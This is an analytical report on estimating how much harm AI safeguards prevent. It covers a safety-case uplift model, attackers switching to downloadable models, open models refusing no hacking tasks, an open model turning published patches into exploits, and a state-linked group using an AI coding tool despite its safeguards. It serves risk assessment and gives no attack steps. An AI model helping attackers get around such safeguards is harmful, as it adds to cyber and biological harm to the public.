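AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they monitor users and ban some of them. Most attackers therefore get less help than tests of the unprotected model suggest. One published method estimates the harm that safeguards prevent from how much they slow attackers down, but most of its inputs are expert judgements. Attackers can also switch to models that anyone can download. In 2026, these trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by about four to seven months.

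### Tests with and without safeguards

Evaluators often switch safeguards off, as Active Site did, to measure the most a model can do. The resulting success rate applies to someone with a stolen model or a downloaded one that never refuses, but is too high for someone with an ordinary account.

An estimate of misuse needs both the success rate for each kind of access and the share of attackers who have it. Suppose attackers succeed 20% of the time with an unprotected model and 8% of the time with a safeguarded one. If one attacker in ten can get the unprotected model and the rest use the safeguarded one, the average success rate is 9.2%, less than half the rate for the unprotected model.

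### From red-team hours to harm per year

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), from AISI, Redwood Research and other groups, sets out the most detailed published method. It describes a hypothetical developer whose model would be dangerous without safeguards. The developer makes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this case, the developer must show that the model with safeguards adds less than a set amount of expected harm.

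The argument covers only novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the person has worked on it for more than two weeks.

Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represents what such an attacker would need. A paid red team then tries to get answers from the protected model, and the developer records how long each member takes. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unprotected model's answer. The developer measures the delay from account bans separately and adds it to the total time.

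The red team's times then go into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, along with six other inputs.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| How long attackers keep trying | Expert judgement |
| Harm per successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success over time, without the model | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success over time, with the unprotected model | Experts' reading of capability evaluations |
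| Requests a novice makes per day | Experts' reading of capability evaluations |
| Extra time that safeguards cost | Red-team exercise |

As in the other risk models, the developer multiplies attempts, harm per success and the chance of success. Here that chance is an average, ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, where p(t) is the chance of success after time t and f(t) describes how long attackers persist. Safeguards enter as a delay:

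p(work time + time lost to safeguards, protected) = p(work time, unprotected)

If an attacker has a 10% chance of success after three months of work with the unprotected model, and safeguards add another three months, the attacker needs six months to reach the same 10%. To estimate how much harm the model adds per year despite its safeguards, the developer calculates the yearly harm expected with the protected model and subtracts the harm expected without the model. Repeating the calculation for the unprotected model and comparing the two results shows how much harm the safeguards prevent.

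Safeguards that only delay attackers can still prevent attacks, because many attackers give up. Righetti estimates that of 100 attackers, about 32 continue for three months, 16 for six and 8 for twelve. Suppose a novice needs three months to reach a 10% chance of success with an unprotected model, six with a protected one and twelve with no model, and that the chance is zero before then and doesn't rise afterwards. The 100 attempts would produce an average of 3.2 successes with the unprotected model, 1.6 with the protected one and 0.8 with no model. The safeguards would therefore cut the model's added risk by two-thirds, from 2.4 successes to 0.8.

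The developer keeps testing after release and must correct any dangerous weakness within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a month was fast enough. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow for attacks that take only days, and that the argument is hard to make where a few requests can cause serious harm. The method therefore works better for assessing the risk of a long biological project than the risk of phishing.

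### The weakest assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and say that some are false, although a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. One assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed. Righetti, by contrast, assumes that more people try when attacks become easier. If news that a model's safeguards had failed attracted new attackers, the uplift model would not count them.

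Another assumption is that AI affects the risk only by changing how long an attack takes. This leaves out people who never start because the company might report them to the police. The risk model also treats attempts as independent, but attackers can share a way past the safeguards, so many attempts could become easier at once.

The red team measures only one of the seven inputs. If the true number of attempts were ten times the experts' estimate, the harm would be ten times the estimate too, however thorough the red team had been. The share of added harm that safeguards prevent is more reliable because the number of attempts and the harm per success cancel out, though it still depends on how long attackers persist. Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and think it is generally better than no model.

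AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions two other arguments developers can make. One is that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous even without safeguards. The other is that society can prepare for the model's abilities, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure against hacking.

### Two ways to release a hacking model

Halstead and Righetti's main estimate of worm damage assumes that anyone can download the AI model and that it has no safeguards. Their survey also asked about two alternatives. In the first, a company keeps the model on its own servers and protects it with refusals and other safeguards. In the second, vetted defenders get the unrestricted model four months before everyone else can download it.

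The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected each policy to reduce the risk. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and experts disagreed about which policies would work best. Because the survey had so few respondents, it is better evidence that the policies would help than of how much they would help.

Respondents thought safeguards would mainly affect less skilled attackers, since sophisticated ones could probably get around them. Several doubted that four months would give defenders enough time, and some argued that releasing the model afterwards would cancel much of the benefit.

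Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that users of popular software install 90% of fixes within two weeks to three months, though they lack good recent data. Four months could therefore be enough time for most users to patch flaws that defenders find and fix in the first few weeks. A larger benefit would come once software makers had used AI to check new products before release, which Halstead and Righetti expect to begin after about 6 to 12 months.

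Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it reveals the flaw before all users have installed the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study of the Firefox browser in which GLM-5.3, a downloadable Chinese model, turned published fixes into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. These exploits needed a click from the victim, so they fall short of the elite exploits in the worm scenario. But they suggest that defenders must distribute fixes quickly as well as find flaws first.

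### Switching to a downloadable model

If one model refuses a request, a person can try another. AISI points out that the developer of a downloadable model can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Such models may also not refuse. In SaferAI's tests, for example, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

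A safeguard can lose much of its benefit if attackers switch to another model. Suppose 100 attackers would each have a 20% chance of success with an unprotected leading model, 15% with a downloadable one and 5% with no AI. Perfect safeguards on the leading model would prevent 15 successes if nobody switched to the downloadable model, 10 if half did and 5 if everyone did.

Substitution also complicates the safety case. The uplift model compares the risk with and without a company's model. If good downloadable models are already available, attackers have a higher chance of success even without the company's model, so it adds less risk. The company could therefore meet its threshold more easily because other models had made the world more dangerous.

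AISI estimated in July 2026 that downloadable models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged the downloadable model GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had by then reached 171. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) warns that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

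A stronger downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, arrived soon afterwards. The Chinese company Moonshot announced it in October and published it for download in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, although neither model completed the hardest one. The lag was therefore about five months, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that the same model was only 93 days behind on general tests on 3 December.

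If the lag stays at about five months, even perfect safeguards on a new closed model would keep its level of hacking ability from determined attackers for only that long. The safeguards could still be useful afterwards, because some people won't switch to an open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and few people own hardware that can run it. Many would have to use a hosting company, which could monitor them. But price is unlikely to stop them. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at its simulated corporate network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, about half the price of the closed models it matched.

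The lag may also be longer for some skills. In July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, the previous version, was far behind leading American models at developing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That skill matters most for the worm scenario.

### Removing hacking material from training

Moonshot tried to limit misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack-related material from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's own test, in which models exploit real software flaws.

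| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival downloadable model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, from 90.5%, but the released model still scored almost 48 points higher than its predecessor. Attackers could also use DeepSeek's model, which scored 85.7%, so the cuts lowered the best score available to them by only about 5 points.

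Unlike training a model to refuse, removing training material has the advantage that an attacker can't recover the missing knowledge just by removing the model's refusals. Clymer and colleagues consider the method's effectiveness an open question, because much dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses. Moonshot's results illustrate the difficulty, since a model that becomes much better at programming may become better at hacking even if it sees fewer examples of attacks.

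### Do safeguards mainly stop the unskilled?

The worm survey's respondents had good reasons to think so. Skilled attackers have more time, money and alternatives. The group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code despite its safeguards, but that case doesn't show how many other skilled groups gave up or chose a different tool. Skilled attackers may also have more to lose if a company sees what they are doing.

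It is also uncertain how well safeguards stop unskilled users. Few of the novices Zhang and colleagues studied mentioned difficulty with safeguards, but they were working on test questions. Once someone shares a way past a safeguard, others may be able to use it without much skill. A trial that gave novices and experts the same model, with its safeguards on, would help settle the question.

Safeguards that stop only unskilled attackers could still prevent most of the harm AI would add. In Righetti's AI scenario, people without a biology doctorate account for about four-fifths of expected attacks. Respondents to the worm survey said that less skilled hackers are numerous, less restrained than states and more likely to cause massive damage by accident.

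However, stopping most attackers doesn't always prevent most of the harm. In the worm scenario, AI lets 2,500 to 25,000 moderately skilled hackers build elite exploits. Safeguards that stopped 99% of them would leave 25 to 250, and one might be enough to release a major worm. Fraud is different because each fraudster can reach only a limited number of victims. If AI-assisted fraudsters all stole similar amounts, stopping 99% of them would prevent about 99% of the losses they cause.

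## The dispute over putting numbers on deliberate attacks

Long before AI became a concern, analysts were arguing about whether anyone can usefully estimate the probability of a deliberate attack. Critics say that attackers, unlike earthquakes, study the defences and choose where to strike. Supporters reply that governments have to set priorities somehow, and that a written estimate at least lets other people find its mistakes. Past forecasts show that experts have misjudged how soon AI would gain certain abilities and how much it would help beginners, but they provide very little evidence about how often people will attack, so they don't settle the argument.

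### The 2008 review of the US bioterrorism assessment

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a computer model that ranked 28 biological agents by risk. It represented an attack as a long series of events, from a group's initial decision to the resulting casualties. Dozens of experts supplied probabilities for these events, including the chance that terrorists would choose a particular agent or target. The White House wanted a new assessment every two years to guide spending on biodefence.

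DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the method. In 2008 the review committee advised against using the assessment for any decision until DHS corrected it. Its main objection was that the probability of an adversary choosing a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee wanted analysts to start from what terrorists want and what they can see of the defences, then work out which attack would suit them best. It also criticised DHS for giving only relative risks, because officials could see that one agent ranked above another but not whether either risk was large. It wanted DHS to drop its calculation of repeated attacks, because a first attack would change all the assumptions.

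In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), five committee members use the September 11 attacks to explain the main objection. They argue that experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another small probability to its using planes. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant.

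The analogy proves less than they suggest. If an attack were certain and equally likely to use any of 100 combinations of target and weapon, each combination would have a probability of only 1%, but the total risk would still be very high. The real problem is estimating the two choices separately, because an attacker who finds a weakness picks a target and a weapon that fit it. Multiplying two averages can therefore make the most dangerous combination look far too unlikely.

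The Department of Homeland Security's *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008) rejects much of the criticism. It says intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims when they estimated probabilities. DHS acknowledged only one of the mathematical errors the committee alleged and said it hadn't affected the results. DHS also said a simpler method had confirmed 75% to 80% of the rankings. Outsiders could check little of this, because the government had classified the original assessment as secret and released only parts of it.

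DHS made a stronger case against the committee's alternatives, which assume that terrorists know which choices will do the most harm. Even the US government, with a decade of sophisticated modelling, couldn't always predict that. Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax near Tokyo in 1993 without realising that it was a harmless vaccine strain. A model that assumes attackers choose well would overestimate the harm from such a group. DHS suggested using the harm attackers expect to cause, but admitted that the necessary data don't exist.

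### Attackers who learn before they act

Gerald Brown, a member of the committee, developed the criticism further with Tony Cox in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). The paper describes an attacker who learns how the defender has ranked five possible attacks. He may avoid the top two because he expects strong defences there, which makes the ranking wrong. Or he may trust the defender's judgement and choose the attack ranked most likely to succeed, which makes the ranking right, but a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

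Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem. In the main example, an attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one plan, which would cut the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or split the budget, which would cut the deaths from either plan to 200,000. Plan B looks better for the attacker, so under a simple analysis the defender should concentrate on B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that he will discover it won't and switch to A.

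| Defence | Expected deaths if the attacker always tries B | Expected deaths if he can check B first |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, which the defender may not know. Brown and Cox recommend choosing defences that work reasonably well across the range of possibilities, and designing systems such as power grids to recover quickly from any attack.

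They were responding to a 2010 defence of the DHS approach by Barry Ezell and co-authors, including Steve Bennett, who had managed the DHS assessment. Ezell and his co-authors argued that every probability, whether it concerns a terrorist or a storm, depends on what the analyst currently knows. They considered expected harm a useful first indicator of terrorism risk.

The example supports Ezell's side more than Brown and Cox acknowledge. An analyst who knew that the attacker could check plan B would estimate a 60% chance of the attacker choosing it and, using the ordinary formula, would recommend splitting the budget. So analysts can account for an attacker who learns when they assign probabilities, if someone asks the experts about it. Brown and Cox agree that analysts can model what attackers might learn. Their objection is strongest when nobody knows what attackers can find out, because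 a single set of probabilities then doesn't show how much the answer could change.

Records of past attacks can mislead in a similar way. In another of their invented examples, type A attacks seem more dangerous because they succeed 46% of the time, compared with 11% for type B, but skilled attackers nearly always chose A and unskilled ones usually chose B.

| Attackers | Success with type A | Success with type B |
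|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 50% | 91% |
| Unskilled | 5% | 10% |
| All | 46% | 11% |

Both groups would succeed more often with B. If the defender strengthened the defences against A and attackers switched to B, the success rate in each group would roughly double.

How much these objections matter for AI depends on the decision being made. A government choosing which port to protect needs to know where attackers will go. An AI company deciding whether a model needs safeguards cares more about the total harm, which may change little if attackers switch from one port to another. But the company must also consider whether attackers would switch from its model to a downloadable one, and a fixed estimate of attempts can't show that.

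### Checking estimates of events that have never happened

*Rare Events* (2009) examines whether scientific models can predict catastrophic terrorism. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, wrote it for the Defense Department. The group found no credible method for making such predictions and concluded that nobody can validate a model of rare events that have not occurred. JASON also called it misguided to argue that the threat was too urgent to wait for normal scientific testing, and warned against building models before collecting careful data.

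Righetti's bioterrorism model puts the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15%, or about 1% if AI helps many more people make a virus. Fifty years without such an epidemic would barely distinguish between the two rates, because the probability of that happening is about 93% at the lower rate and 61% at the higher one.

JASON proposed predicting small events that happen often enough to check, then extrapolating to larger ones. Seismologists do this with earthquakes, which become about ten times rarer with each step up the Richter scale. Deaths in terrorist attacks follow a similar pattern. In JASON's data, which cover 1968 to 2006, attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 24 times rarer. From this pattern and a rate of 240 deadly attacks a year, JASON calculated about a 7% chance that an attack at least as deadly as the one on New York in 2001 would happen somewhere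 in the world within ten years.

No attack that deadly happened in the following decade, but this is almost no evidence about whether the estimate was right, because that outcome was very likely under a forecast of either 7% or 1%. JASON treated the calculation mainly as a lesson in questioning assumptions. The number of attacks might not stay constant, and a curve based on guns and explosives can't predict the use of a nuclear weapon.

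The same difficulty is severe in biology. The recent cases in START's database all involve toxins, so we could learn little about epidemics from a curve based on them. JASON suggested collecting data on hoaxes, threats and attempts to buy restricted materials as well, and checking whether they rise and fall with actual attacks. Hacking and fraud suit the approach much better, because small cases are common and large ones often use the same methods.

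### The nuclear precedent

SaferAI's researchers compare their work on cyberattacks to WASH-1400, a 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that was the first to apply probabilities systematically to reactor safety. The study drew fierce criticism, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But it had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year developed from such faults. Regulators later adopted a numerical limit of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation.

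This is good evidence that an imperfect model can direct attention to the right place, but weaker evidence that the method will work for deliberate attacks. Engineers can count how often pumps and valves fail, and 400 reactors running at the regulatory limit would still produce one damaged core every 25 years, so there is some chance of noticing if the estimates are badly wrong. Attackers, unlike valves, also adapt to defenses. DHS's 2006 assessment used methods from the same nuclear tradition, and its critics objected on the basis of this difference.

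The precedent fits some parts of a cyberattack better than others. Researchers can test repeatedly whether a hacker with AI gets into a network, much as engineers test a valve, but they can't find out by testing how many hacking gangs will form next year.

### One large question or many small ones

In an online discussion of SaferAI's nine models, a critic argued that it would be better to show cybersecurity experts an AI model, describe everything it can do and ask them how much harm it will cause in a year. SaferAI instead asks about each stage of an attack and combines the answers.

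The critic mainly worried that a stage-by-stage model can omit something large enough to change the result. Suppose an attack costs $1,000 to attempt and pays $10,000 if it works. With an 8% chance of success, the attacker loses an average of $200 per attempt, so few people will bother. If AI raises the chance to 16%, each attempt earns an average of $600, and the number of attempts could rise sharply. Companies would then spend more on security as their losses grew, the easiest targets would disappear, and governments might step in. An expert who gives one overall estimate can allow for all these changes.

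SaferAI's researchers replied that experts had told them narrow questions were easier to answer. They cited older research in which breaking a question into parts produced better estimates, though they acknowledged this research might not apply to their kind of model. Experts who answer one broad question may also be imagining different attacks, so it is hard to tell why they disagree. And a single total doesn't show which part of an attack contributes most to the risk, which defenders need to know.

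The critic was not persuaded by the claim that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. If experts agree on every part but not on the total, they must disagree about how to combine the parts, and using a model the organisers chose would hide that disagreement.

Neither side had direct evidence about which approach is more accurate. SaferAI's model partly accounts for the profit motive, because experts estimate how many more gangs and attempts to expect at each level of AI ability. But it doesn't account for changes over time as attackers see others succeed and defenders respond. SaferAI's researchers agreed that this is probably its biggest drawback, but they doubted that a broad question would solve it, since an expert would have to work out the same reactions in their head. They would like to use both approaches and compare the results, but experts' time is expensive. One scenario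 took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

The worm study used both a stage-by-stage model and respondents' direct estimates. Halstead and Righetti report that the two methods gave risks of a similar size, but that respondents disagreed strongly about individual factors, such as how willing states are to release a worm. Narrow questions therefore don't always produce agreement. The similar totals only modestly support either approach, because the respondents had read a draft of the report before answering.

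The Forecasting Research Institute's bioterrorism survey asked experts directly about total risk, so nobody can tell what they were assuming when they gave answers that are hard to reconcile. Righetti's bioterrorism model appears to contain an error in the rate of assassination plots, but a reader can find and correct it. However, a direct question is less likely than a model to leave out something the organisers didn't think of. Using both methods and investigating any large difference between their estimates is therefore a sensible use of a limited budget.

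### The 2005 Lugar survey

*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) is one of the few old expert surveys whose forecast period has ended. US senator Richard Lugar sent questions to 132 security specialists and received 85 replies. The table compares their average estimates for the following ten years with what happened.

| Attack somewhere in the world within ten years | Average estimate | Outcome |
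|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 29% | None |
| Major biological attack | 33% | None |
| Major chemical attack | 31% | Sarin attack in Syria, 2013 |
| Major radiological attack on a city | 40% | None |

The three attacks that didn't happen are weak evidence that the estimates were too high. If the estimates were right and the risks were independent, there was a 29% chance that none of the three would happen. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) remarked that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for the survey's five-year estimates to be valid, but even the highest of them, 27% for a radiological attack, left a 73% chance of no such attack.

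The survey's forecasts of new nuclear powers are easier to judge because they are counts. The median respondent expected four new nuclear-armed countries within ten years and six within twenty. By 2025 there had been one, North Korea, which tested its first weapon in 2006. Only three of the 63 people who answered the twenty-year question predicted fewer than two.

One possible reason for the high estimates is self-interest. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) cites a *Wall Street Journal* column on the survey by Carl Bialik. He argued that a greater risk makes experts' knowledge more valuable and can bring them funding, while politicians commission such surveys to raise awareness. Lugar had co-founded the main US programme for securing Soviet weapons, and none of the respondents thought their country was spending too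 much on such work. People who consider a danger serious are also more likely to make a career of it, so this doesn't prove bias. Either way, the respondents were not a neutral sample, and Lugar said the survey wasn't meant to be a scientific poll.

People also misreported the numbers when repeating them. Lugar put the combined ten-year risk of all four kinds of attack at "as much as 70%". A headline quoted by Baxter and colleagues reported this as a 70% chance of nuclear terrorism. An academic paper described the 29% as the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States, although the question covered the whole world.

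### Wrong dates and untested attack rates

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI. AI matched the best virologists on a written test at least five years earlier than most experts had expected. The worm survey's median dates for AI that helps hackers build elite exploits, 2031 and 2029, may also be too late, but nobody has run the study needed to find out. In Active Site's laboratory trial, however, beginners with AI did about a fifth as well as forecasters had expected.

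People may have made both mistakes because they underestimate how fast AI improves at well-defined tasks and overestimate how easily a beginner can turn that ability into practical results. This is only a plausible guess, because it rests on one large laboratory trial and two forecasts of dates, one of them still open. The virologists' especially high predictions for the trial also fit Bialik's suspicion about experts, but the virologists could have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

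In Righetti's model, AI that helps people make a virus raises the annual chance of an epidemic by about 0.9 percentage points. If that ability arrived four years earlier than expected, the world would face roughly 3.6 points of extra risk over those years, but the estimate for each year with the ability would stay the same. An error about attack rates would change the annual estimate itself. If people attempt attacks ten times less often than Righetti assumes, that estimate is about ten times too high, whenever the ability arrives.

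New models and trials regularly expose errors in estimates of dates and skills, but there is no comparable test for estimates of attack rates. In biology, Righetti's rates imply far more attempts than START's database contains, but the public record isn't enough to tell whether the rates are too high or most attempts went unrecorded.
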